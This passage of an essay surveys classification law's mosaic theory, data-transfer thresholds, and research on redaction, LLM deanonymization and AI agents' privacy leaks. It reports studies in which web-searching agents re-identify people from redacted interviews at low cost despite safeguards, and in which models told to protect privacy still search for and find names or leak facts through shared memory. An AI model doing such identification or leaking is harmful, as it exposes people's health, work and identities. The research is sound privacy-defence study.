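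Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items on two conditions. The items together must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standard for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. NASA's version of the rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 1203.302*, has the same conditions. The order is still in force, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* describes it as the current basis for withholding classified records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies.

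On paper the rule is fairly narrow, because it requires a relationship among the items, not just a large number of them. Quist describes a 1978 case that shows how specific this relationship can be. The National Security Council refused to release the unclassified titles of its policy studies in the order it had produced them. The government argued that foreign analysts could use the list to learn which events worried the president's staff and how they reacted. The court agreed, but left the requester free to ask for an edited list in scrambled order. If the order is what makes the list sensitive, scrambling it protects the secret without withholding every title.

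Courts have not always held agencies to such a specific requirement. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a reporter asked for four ratings of each of the Army's 168 major combat units. An Army regulation described a single unit's ratings as unclassified. The trial court ordered the Army to release the ratings, pointing out that different people could request them one unit at a time. The appeals court reversed, relying on sworn statements by three generals. Meanwhile, the Army had changed its regulation to make even a single unit's ratings confidential. This closed the gap the trial court had noticed, but it also restricted access for everyone who needed only one unit's ratings.

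A 1987 case about indexes of defence research produced a better test, one that a judge can apply without expertise in intelligence. The appeals court accepted that a compilation of unclassified titles could be classified, but sent the case back to the trial court to settle several questions of fact. One was whether many of the entries also appeared in the National Technical Information Service's catalogue, which is available at public libraries.

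### The mosaic theory

Lawyers call the general argument behind these cases the mosaic theory. It holds that a fact of little use by itself can become valuable to an adversary who can combine it with other facts. The theory's best-known image comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), in which opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the interception of their messages. An appeals court allowed the government to refuse to say whether it had intercepted any, comparing intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands of harmless-looking pieces. The case concerned the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit, but courts also applied the same reasoning to requests for records.

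The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a FOIA case about MKULTRA, the CIA's research programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names. The agency could also withhold the names of institutions where they had worked, because a knowledgeable observer could identify a researcher from an institution's name. Here the Court could at least identify the secret and the inference that would expose it.

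David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, argued in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) that agencies had begun to use the theory more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Pozen considered the theory "essentially valid" but found that agencies applied it in ways that were impossible to disprove and open to abuse. An agency that uses it this way can withhold almost anything. If a judge finds a fact harmless, the agency can reply that the judge doesn't know what an adversary could combine it with. If a similar fact has been public for years without visible harm, the agency can reply that the harm is hidden or that the adversary hasn't yet found the missing piece.

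The government responds that judges cannot see the other pieces. In a 1972 case that Quist quotes, an appeals court warned that "what may seem trivial to the uninformed" may matter greatly to someone with a broader view. This is true, but it is a reason to show judges the other pieces rather than to bypass their review. An agency could tell the judge in private what the secret is, which other facts would expose it and why an adversary probably has them. Pozen also wanted courts to examine mosaic claims more closely. Jaffer (2010) notes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of how facts combine, but that governments usually use it to argue for something.

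Dwork and Naor's proof implies that a gate would have to block everything informative if it blocked each item that could combine with some other fact to cause harm. Requiring a minimum probability of harm helps only if the minimum is high enough. If each of 1,000 documents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a dangerous combination, a gate that blocks at that probability withholds all of them, and on average 999 are false positives. A usable gate needs a stopping rule, such as a list of the secrets to protect, evidence about what the adversary already has, or a limit on how many items may be released.

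Nobody knows how often American officials withhold harmless information. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) reports that agencies made 58,501 original classification decisions in 2017 and 49 million derivative ones, which apply existing decisions to new documents. The government has not published these totals since, because the agencies' data were too poor. Even good totals would not show how many of the decisions were mistaken.

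The Pentagon has asked Congress for broad authority to withhold records without classifying them, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026). The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says the records would have to be controlled unclassified information and concern national security, and the defense secretary would have to determine in writing that the harm from disclosure outweighs the public interest. The last condition requires a judgement about each withholding but sets no numerical limit.

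### Rules with numbers

The US Justice Department uses numbers in its rule on bulk sensitive personal data, Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which took effect in April 2025. The rule prohibits some transfers of Americans' data to countries such as China, Russia and Iran, or to people and companies connected with them, and sets conditions on others. For most data it applies only above these thresholds:

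| Type of data | Applies to data on more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise locations | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

The count covers all transactions between the same two parties in the previous 12 months, so a company cannot avoid the rule by sending 20,000 patients' health records to one buyer in four batches. Removing names or encrypting the data does not avoid it either, which makes sense because researchers have often re-identified people from records without names.

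The rule also takes some account of combinations by subjecting a dataset with several types of data to the lowest of their thresholds. On their own, health records on 5,000 people would fall below the limit for health data, and the locations of 500 phones would fall below the limit for location data. A dataset combining them would be over the limit, because the location limit of 1,000 would then apply to the health records as well.

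Any exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since the 10,001st health record adds hardly any danger. But a company can compare its record count with the threshold before a sale, and a court can do the same afterwards without guessing what a foreign intelligence service knows. A clinic that sends 50 patients' records to a specialist abroad can usually tell that it is below the threshold. The officials who could not say whether 23 silo locations were classified had no numerical threshold to apply.

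Size thresholds miss harm that depends on whose data is sold. The locations of 500 phones could expose every soldier at a base. The Justice Department therefore set no minimum for location data from listed government sites, or for data that a seller markets as linked to government employees. The department also does not add up sales by unrelated companies, so two sellers could each send the same buyer health records on 9,000 different people without either reaching the threshold. The thresholds give an individual little protection, because a single phone's location history can reveal its owner's home, workplace and doctor.

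Limits on the number of items work best when each item adds roughly the same risk. That is a fair approximation for health records but a poor one for dangerous knowledge. A student might ask a thousand harmless chemistry questions, while someone planning harm might need only four answers. A limit low enough to stop the second person would also stop the student almost at once. Blocking the whole subject, as some AI safeguards have done with biology, prevents the student from getting any answers.

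## Redacting text when readers can infer what was removed

A limit on the number of records, or a ban on a whole subject, either stops a document or lets it through unchanged. Organizations often want something in between, so they remove the sensitive parts of a text and use the rest. Hospitals do this before sharing doctors' notes, and some companies do it before an employee's question goes to an outside AI service. Redaction software looks mainly for names, dates and numbers. But ordinary words can also identify a person, and language models have made it much easier to work out whom they describe.

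### Four ways to find sensitive text

Suppose a manager pastes this invented note into a chatbot and asks for a kind reply:

> Ruth Calloway (staff no. 48213) has asked for leave from 4 March. She is the only vet on the island and used to row for her country. She is in treatment for a drinking problem. Her email is r.calloway@example.org.

The simplest way to find sensitive material is to search for patterns. A rule can look for five digits after "staff no.", or for the usual form of a date or an email address. Some rules also check the digits arithmetically. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a privacy filter for chatbot users that treats a 16-digit number as a payment card only if it passes a standard checksum, which nine in ten random numbers fail. In the manager's note, patterns catch the staff number, the date and the email address but miss the name, because names have no fixed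 form.

Named-entity recognition detects the name using a model trained on labelled examples to identify words that refer to people, places and organizations. The model can recognise "Ruth Calloway" from the surrounding sentence without having seen the name before.

Fingerprinting software looks for known documents. It computes short codes from overlapping runs of words in every file the organization considers confidential, and compares them with codes from the outgoing text. If the manager copied the note from a personnel file, most of the codes match and the software can block the note, but few or none match if the manager typed it from memory.

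A language-model classifier classifies text by its meaning, so it can detect that a note concerns an employee's health even if the note contains no medical code or phrase from a list. It can then block the note or remove whatever its instructions cover.

Blocking would protect the vet but leave the manager without a reply, so many tools redact instead. Patterns and named-entity recognition together turn the note into this:

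> NAME (staff no. NUMBER) has asked for leave from DATE. She is the only vet on the island and used to row for her country. She is in treatment for a drinking problem. Her email is ADDRESS.

Suppose a redactor removes every name, date and number from a text about a woman's treatment, but leaves in that she is the only vet on her island and used to be a rower. Anyone who lives on the island would still know who she is. A stranger could work it out too. If 60 islands in the country have exactly one vet, and half of those vets are women, 30 people fit. A local newspaper's profile of a rower who became a vet would narrow them down to one, and the stranger would then know about her treatment.

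### Inferring personal details

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed that language models could automatically infer personal details from what people write. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled the users' locations, ages, incomes and other attributes by hand. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time. In one example, a commenter complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the commenter lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make them.

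The researchers then removed the places, people, organizations, dates and numbers that a commercial Microsoft tool could detect. GPT-4's accuracy on locations fell only from about 86% to 55%. The tool worked best on details that users had stated outright, where accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. For the details that human labellers found hardest to infer, accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%. These figures measure agreement with the researchers' own labels, which the users did not confirm. Inferring someone's city is also much less revealing than learning their name.

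### From details to names

To test whether models can identify someone from such details, researchers need anonymous texts whose authors they know. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each user's posts, removed names, account handles and web addresses, and gave the summary to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. When it did name someone, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

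Lermen and colleagues also tested the reverse search, from a known person to an anonymous account. They searched for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, the language models found 45.1% of these people, while an adapted version of the method from the Netflix study found 0.1%. All 987 people had an account in the pool, which makes the task easier than a real search.

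The models did much worse when the texts contained little information. In another test, Lermen and colleagues tried to link Reddit users' comments in one film forum to the same users' comments in others, using only their opinions of films. Recall was 2.8% at 99% precision. At 90% precision, recall ranged from 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

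In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether AI models could identify people from redacted interviews. They chose 822 people who had taken questions on a Reddit forum under their real identities. A language model wrote an invented interview about each person's use of AI at work, based on facts from web pages the person had linked to. Reviewers then removed names and other direct identifiers. The best five of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Most models also made many wrong guesses, but their confidence ratings often helped separate the right guesses from the wrong ones. In the six strongest set-ups with web search, keeping only high-confidence guesses raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. Kimi K3, one of these models, still had a recall of 39.4% after this filtering.

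Three of the models could name 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web, presumably because those people appeared in their training data. A model without web access can therefore still identify some people, particularly well-known ones.

Identification no longer requires a specially designed algorithm either. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 two slightly altered film ratings and only general instructions, in plain English, to find the matching record among 1,000 Netflix subscribers. It succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original algorithm, though a pool of 1,000 is small.

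### The Anthropic Interviewer dataset

In all these tests, researchers could check each guess against a known answer. They could not do this for a set of real interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work, and Anthropic had redacted some details. The scientists had also described a recent research project from first idea to final result.

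In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that 24 of the scientists interviewed had discussed published work, and used a language model with web search to look for it. The model returned seven high-confidence matches. Li compared the interviews with the publications by hand and accepted six, a quarter of the 24 but about 5% of all the scientists. A match to a paper with several authors does not show which author gave the interview, though some of the matches were to dissertations, which have a single author. Each search took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li also found that the models' existing safeguards did not reliably prevent this kind of use.

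Some of the scientists had criticised their colleagues or expressed doubts about their own technical skills. When Li reported the results, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to publication of the raw interviews, and that it had advised those who wanted anonymity not to share identifying details. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That is a reasonable account of what the participants had agreed to, but Anthropic was also conceding that the redaction could not be relied on. Its advice may have been difficult to follow, because it is hard to describe a research project in detail without identifying it.

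Later searches of the same interviews matched different numbers of people. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists, and it named 11. They judged nine of these correct and rejected two because the interviews contradicted the proposed person's career. Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 people (3.4%). In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026), from the same research group, kept 53 after expert review.

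No interviewee has confirmed any of these matches. Requiring the same answer several times removes lucky guesses, but a model can make the same mistake every time if a misleading clue points to the wrong person. The counts also exclude people the models failed to find, so the true number of identifiable people could be higher or lower. Ko and colleagues had the same difficulty with search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. Their agent proposed 10 people who fitted public evidence. However, the researchers chose the 40 histories they tested because these contained repeated clues, so the result does not show how many AOL users could be identified.

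### People with rich public traces

A defender of redaction can object that these studies chose people who are unusually easy to find. Someone who links a Hacker News account to LinkedIn evidently does not mind being recognised, and someone who answers strangers' questions on Reddit may well have a website, press coverage or a public career. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate for the whole population. Recall in their data varied widely with the person, averaging 51% on high-confidence guesses for professors, whose employers and papers are easy to look up, and 6% for actors.

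Lermen and colleagues reply that the rate of false guesses should be no higher for ordinary users, even if recall is lower. But precision could still fall sharply. If the agent had correctly named about 23 of the 338 people, a tenth as many as it did, and had still made 25 wrong guesses, its precision would have been 48% instead of 90%.

They also estimate from a test on Reddit that language models could find 9% of the people who have a match, at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 has one. Among a million people, that would be nine correct matches out of a possible 100, and at most one false match. The test included only 5,000 people without a match, far too few to establish an error rate of one in a million.

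The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that half of all redacted texts are identifiable. It is less useful as a defence of redaction, because the software treats a professor's interview and an actor's the same way and cannot detect which one a stranger could trace. Public traces also grow, and Li points out that some scientists described papers still under review, which may become identifiable once published. Only strangers need public traces to identify someone, so the vet's neighbours could recognise her from the redacted note even if she had never appeared on the internet.

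### Scoring a document by what it reveals

Developers usually test redaction software by counting how many names and other marked items it removes, but software that scores nearly perfectly can still leave a lot of personal information for readers to infer. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, counted what a language model could still infer about each person. In 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, a named-entity model removed 99.7% of direct identifiers, such as names, but a language model could still infer about two thirds of the personal details. This does not mean it could identify two thirds of the people, because details such as sex and nationality counted as much as a name.

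Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, estimated how likely a reader is to identify the person described in a redacted text. They generated texts about 100 people with realistic combinations of attributes from a US census survey and ran them through 12 redaction tools. A language model then guessed the attributes from what was left. If it recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, the researchers counted the person as identified. Otherwise, they used Rocher and colleagues' model to estimate the chance of picking the right person out of the US population, and counted the person as identified if that chance was above one in five.

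When the original text gave the details in a standard form, an average of 44% of the people remained identifiable after redaction. When it gave them in an unusual form, such as slang or odd formatting, 69% remained identifiable. When it only implied the personal attributes, the tools hardly helped, lowering the share from 32% to 28%. The researchers deliberately chose people with identifying combinations of attributes, so the percentages are useful for comparing tools but do not describe typical documents. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool, did much worse in other languages, leaving 88% of people identifiable in Spanish compared with 48% in English.

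An organization could use such a score as a gate, and block or rewrite any document above a chosen risk. This is better than checking one word at a time because it covers combinations, but it can only include attributes that have population statistics. Krčo and colleagues used nine, including state, sex, birth date and occupation. If the vet's island were American, the score would probably be based on little more than her sex and occupation. Many thousands of people fit that description, so the gate would pass the note.

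As with patient records, the risk also depends on what else the reader has. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) used a small language model to fill in the masked items in 127 judgments of the same European court. With general background texts, such as legal reports and case summaries, the model restored 15% of the items exactly, and only 7% of the direct identifiers. When the background texts included the original judgments, it restored 57% of the items. Redaction therefore worked fairly well only against a reader without the originals.

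### Rewriting text against an attacker

A gate can also use a language model to simulate an attacker before releasing text. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes adversarial anonymization, in which one model tries to infer personal attributes from a text, another rewrites the passages that revealed them, and the two steps repeat. The vet might become "an animal-care worker in a remote community who used to compete in sport". Staab and colleagues report that this method beat commercial anonymizers on both privacy and usefulness across tests with 13 models.

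In later tests, the method's performance depended heavily on its instructions. Given the full list of 15 attributes to hide, it left only 2% of Krčo and colleagues' subjects identifiable when the text gave details in standard form. Given only five of those attributes, it left 44% identifiable, no better than the average tool. Oh and colleagues found that it protected 87% of personal details in short online posts, compared with 60% for named-entity masking, and that the two scored equally for readability and preserved meaning. In the long court judgments it protected only 36%, while the same language model protected 67% when it simply removed listed categories of information.

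The rewriting protected people less well than simple removal did, partly because it tried to protect only the person who had brought the case, and the judgments mention about four people on average. But it protected even that person less well, so its focus on one person explains only part of the difference.

Li and colleagues tried to improve the method by adapting the list to each text. In their system, AURA, a model with web search first looks for details that could identify the interviewee. AURA then replaces only the risky passages, choosing among several rewrites by how much each reveals and how much useful content it keeps. They tested it on the 53 Anthropic interviews they had matched to people, using three models as attackers. To measure usefulness, they paired facts about each interviewee with things the interviewee had said, and checked how many of the 4,758 pairs a language model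 could still recover.

| Method | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with a short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymization | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with an adapted list | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, weakest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |
| Differentially private rewriting, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

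The ranges cover the three attackers and, for AURA, three versions of the system. The adapted list evidently made most of the difference to privacy, because when AURA used the same eight fixed attributes and the same language model as adversarial anonymization, attackers re-identified about 11 interviews on average with either method. Most of the information that AURA lost was about the interviewees' backgrounds, and more than 96% of the facts about what they had said remained. That loss would matter less to a researcher studying opinions about AI than to one comparing opinions between professions.

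The test was demanding in that it used only interviews a model had already matched to a person. But with a sample of only 53, even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Attackers also gain access to better models over time. In a sample of Wen and Li's invented interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) named 42% of the people before any redaction, and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) named 95%. An organization that publishes a rewritten interview therefore has to consider later models as well as the ones it tested.

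Wen and Li found that fairly small changes can help if they are in the right places. They used Presidio to mask the named entities in 143 interviews that at least one model had identified. This changed 0.42% of the characters and lowered the models' average success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%, but 85.3% of the interviews were still identified by at least one model. They then trained a small model on successful attacks to find identifying passages. Removing those passages changed 2.64% of the characters and lowered the average success rate to 35.1%. Replacing true details with false ones worked about as well, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors, and false details can mislead legitimate readers.

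### Redacting prompts before they reach an AI service

An AI provider has little reason to find out who the vet is. But it may store the manager's prompt, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand. Redaction works well for details like card numbers, passwords and staff numbers, which nobody can work out from the rest of the text. When a text contained one direct identifier in its standard form, the best of the four tools Krčo and colleagues compared missed it only 1% of the time.

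Jathanna's filter replaces personal information with realistic substitutes and puts the originals back into the chatbot's answer. On 1,124 test queries, it detected personal information with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 98.87%, though Jathanna had tuned some settings on the same queries. The substitutes preserved the meaning of the queries better than blank labels did. In a separate test on 100 queries, a language model recovered none of the original values.

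That last result does not show that the people were unidentifiable. A randomly chosen substitute contains no information about the original name, so the model could not infer one from the other. If the filter changed "Ruth Calloway" to "Anna Pike", she would still be identifiable as the only vet on the island. The filter warns users about some risky combinations, such as birth date, sex and ZIP code, but a fixed list is unlikely to include being a vet, living on a particular island and having rowed for one's country.

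The AI service might even identify someone when nobody has asked it to. In 20 of Ko and colleagues' test cases, the user gave Claude 4.5 an anonymous dataset and a second one with names, and asked only for an ordinary analysis. In 16 of those cases, the model linked the anonymous records to the right person. Telling the model to protect privacy reduced such links but made it worse at its task. Wen and Li found that models given a similar instruction often withheld the name but still searched for it. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name on the web.

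An organization should therefore treat redacted prompts about people as personal data, with the same limits on access and storage as the originals. Rewriting can reduce the risk further, but an organization that uses an outside AI service for this sends out the text it wanted to protect. Li and colleagues got comparable results from models an organization can run on its own computers. However, the versions with an adapted list also relied on web searches, and a search for a vet who used to row could itself reveal whom the text is about.

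Sending less is often the safest change. The manager could ask for a kind reply to an employee who has requested leave, and add the name and date afterwards. The letter would be nearly as good, and the AI service would never receive the details about the island, the rowing or the treatment. This does not work for a doctor who wants advice on an unusual case, because the unusual details are the reason for asking. The doctor would need a model that runs inside the hospital, or an outside service that the hospital trusts with identifiable records.

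## When the setting decides whether sharing is harmful

Patients expect their doctor to send their records to a specialist, but would be appalled if the doctor sent the same records to a newspaper. Redaction software treats both messages alike because the text is the same. To tell them apart, a gate needs some account of what makes sharing acceptable. Researchers who test AI assistants mostly use an account called contextual integrity.

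### The five parts of a flow

Nissenbaum (2004) argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that each social setting has norms about what information is appropriate there and how people may pass it on. Public surveillance often collects only what any passer-by could see, but it can still violate privacy by breaking those norms.

As researchers now use it, the theory describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the terms on which the sender passes it on. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a patient who shares their medical data with a doctor for a check-up, and stress that leaving out any of the five makes a judgement inconclusive.

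*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional man, Douglas Perry, who has mild hypertension (high blood pressure). The first two flows below come from the paper's example, and the other two extend it.

| Sender | Recipient | Terms | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry's AI assistant | His doctor | To book a physical exam | Yes |
| Perry's AI assistant | His financial adviser | To ask for an investment plan | No |
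| His doctor | A cardiologist | To get advice on his treatment | Yes |
| His doctor | The same cardiologist | As an anecdote at dinner | No |

Suppose all four messages contain the sentence "Douglas Perry has mild hypertension". The sentence identifies the person and the type of information, but not the sender, the recipient or the terms. A gate that receives only this sentence must block all four flows or pass all four, and either way it gets two wrong. Adding the sender and recipient would let it tell the first two flows apart, but the last two differ only in their terms.

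*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no observer, human or computer, can judge whether sharing is harmful from the text of a conversation alone. Real messages often contain clues about the setting, such as a greeting to a named adviser, but a gate can use only the clues the writer happened to include.

### Testing assistants with long memories

Early tests of AI assistants used simple situations, often with a single secret. In ConfAIde, a benchmark from 2023, GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time. PrivacyLens, from 2024, showed that models could state a privacy norm and then break it while carrying out a task.

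Assistants now remember facts from earlier conversations, so they can reveal far more. Mireshghallah and colleagues wrote profiles of ten invented people, with an average of 147 facts each. For tasks such as writing to a landlord or applying for a loan, GPT-5 labelled which facts were needed and which should not be shared. It did this in the role of three people with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept a label only if all three roles produced it. They then gave models a task and all the facts about a person.

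| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The leaks included a suspended nursing licence in a message to a landlord and a divorce case number in a message to a benefits office. GPT-5 broke norms it had endorsed in all three roles, so its failures were not simply disagreements with the people who wrote the test.

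These percentages count a fact as leaked if it appeared even once across five attempts at each task. With one attempt at one task, GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the facts, but that rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times. A fact with a 1 in 700 chance of appearing in each of 200 messages would have about a 25% chance of appearing in at least one. Someone who inspected a few messages could therefore conclude that the assistant was safe and miss leaks that might appear over a year of use.

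The models usually recognised which area of life was relevant, but had trouble choosing among the facts within it. In messages to a university's financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 81.7% of the necessary financial facts, but leaked 14.3% of the financial facts it should have withheld. When told to be more careful, it leaked less but left out more of what the recipient needed.

### Newer models and shared assistants

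More recent models still have this difficulty. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 265 workplace scenarios in which several employees share an AI system. Scheduling a meeting, for example, requires knowing that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that they have a medical appointment. Every scenario has a correct solution that reveals nothing inappropriate. The results below are for a single agent with access to all the information and strict instructions to protect privacy.

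| Model | Inappropriate facts used | Tasks solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 73.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 70.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 83.3% |

Gupta and colleagues counted a fact if the agent included it in its summary of relevant information in any of three runs. Some of these facts might never have reached the final message, so the percentages probably overstate what an outsider would learn. They also come from a different test than GPT-5's 25.1%, so comparing the two can't show whether models have improved since.

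GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate depended heavily on the type of fact. It used 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task, 35.7% of the private details attached to something it needed (such as the reason for an absence), and 42.9% of the facts that seemed relevant but that the employer's rules excluded. A gate that looked for off-topic personal information would therefore catch almost none of these errors.

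Giving each employee a separate agent reduced the share of inappropriate facts for every model, to 11.4% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Sol. But the agents had to ask one another for information and often missed some of it. Fable 5.1 gathered 67.5% of the necessary facts, compared with 98.7% when it worked alone. Across all designs and models, at least 79.6% of runs either broke a norm or missed a necessary fact, though a single error among many facts was enough for a run to fail.

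With memory added, Sol's separate agents gathered more of the necessary facts and sent each other fewer inappropriate ones. But the rate at which information reached employees who should not have it rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the privacy instructions. A gate on the agents' messages would have shown an improvement, because much of the inappropriate sharing had moved to the shared memory.

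Other workplace tests gave similar results. In *CI-Work* (2026), agents violated privacy norms in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, and the more useful agents often had higher violation rates. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning resolved this conflict between usefulness and privacy.

### When several harmless answers reveal a secret

An assistant can follow the norms for each fact and still reveal something that no single fact contains. Yang, Yang and colleagues built 288 such cases in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026). In one, a user asks the assistant to write to a letting office about a changed payment date. Four earlier conversations show, only when combined, that the payment is part of a plan for repaying rent arrears at a particular community centre. The message does not need to include this.

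Yang and colleagues ran the cases through six memory systems, with the same small open model writing the answers. The model stated the full secret in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. When it was given complete transcripts of the earlier conversations instead, it did so in 22.9%. The memory systems evidently offered some protection by losing or failing to retrieve a piece of the secret, but users shouldn't rely on that.

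Disclosure depended on the links between records as well as their contents. In 207 cases, the researchers replaced the names and identifiers that connected different records but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with one memory system and from 16.4% to 7.7% with another. A gate that checked each record for sensitive details would have found the same details before and after the replacement.

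The pieces can also be spread over several agents. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) created 119 scenarios in which each agent holds one harmless table. One agent might match customer numbers to names, another customer numbers to purchases, and a third products to health conditions in insurance claims. Someone who combines their answers could learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is checking himself for one. Other scenarios use the same kind of combination for a harmless purpose, so a defence that refuses everything scores badly.

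| What the agents do | Gemini 2.5 Pro: secrets protected | Gemini 2.5 Pro: harmless requests served | GPT-5: secrets protected | GPT-5: harmless requests served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step about their own table | 34.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| Also consult a list of sensitive combinations and earlier questions | 39.1% | 73.9% | 92.1% | 64.0% |
| Also estimate what the asker knows and intends | 96.6% | 52.9% | 94.2% | 61.6% |
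| Pool their histories and let any agent veto an answer | 89.9% | 69.7% | 88.0% | 66.3% |

With step-by-step reasoning alone, Gemini protected 34.1% of the secrets but also failed to serve 34.1% of the harmless requests, so it was not distinguishing between the two. The secrets it "protected" were probably ones that the asker failed to work out for ordinary reasons. GPT-5 did distinguish between secrets and harmless requests, and it improved greatly once it had the list and the earlier questions, with no loss on harmless requests. Gemini gained much less from the same information, so a stateful gate also needs a model that can use the information it stores.

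In every scenario, Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan, which a real attacker would have to work out. But in all the stronger defences, they gave the agents a list of the combinations to protect. An organization could write such a list for a few known secrets, but it could hardly foresee every fact that its tables might reveal together. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes leaks by combination as the kind of leak that controls on individual steps do least to address.

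### Giving the gate the recipient and purpose

The most direct fix is to supply the missing parts of the flow. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi et al., 2025) reports that clearing up ambiguities in the context improved the precision of models' privacy judgements by up to 13.3% and their recall by up to 22.3%. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a small module that developers can add to an agent to make it more sensitive to privacy norms.

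Gupta and colleagues tried PrivacyChecker on the output of GPT-5.6 Sol. It cut the share of inappropriate facts included in the output from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of necessary facts included also fell, from 97.0% to 77.9%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how easily someone can supply the missing facts. A colleague can ask again about a meeting time, but an emergency doctor may not know that a patient's allergy was left out.

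Such a gate needs data on who is sending the information, who will receive it, who it is about and why the recipient needs it. The email program can supply the address, and an employer's directory can show that the address belongs to someone in human resources. The purpose usually has to come from the user's request. The gate also needs the norm, which can come from a written policy or from the model's judgement.

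In Yang and colleagues' tests, a filter given a list of the facts each task permitted sharing reduced disclosure from 13.9% to zero with one memory system and from 11.1% to 0.3% with another. A general instruction to protect privacy reduced it only to 13.2% and 5.9%. Much of the filter's advantage probably came from those lists, which the researchers had written for each task. Office workers don't usually write such a list before asking for an email.

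### Training models to reason about the flow

Developers can instead try to teach a model the norms. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) first asked models to reason explicitly about what a task required them to disclose. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on about 700 synthetic examples. The models made substantially fewer inappropriate disclosures while maintaining their task performance, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark.

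The results on harder tests are less encouraging. In Yang and colleagues' own cases, the trained model still disclosed some secrets, though fewer than the original model, and it completed fewer tasks. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) points out that the training did not cover agents that use tools or have long memories. *PrivacyAlign*'s own trained model did badly in Gupta and colleagues' test, using 76.2% of the inappropriate facts. It had only 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so this result is weak evidence of how the same training would affect a large model.

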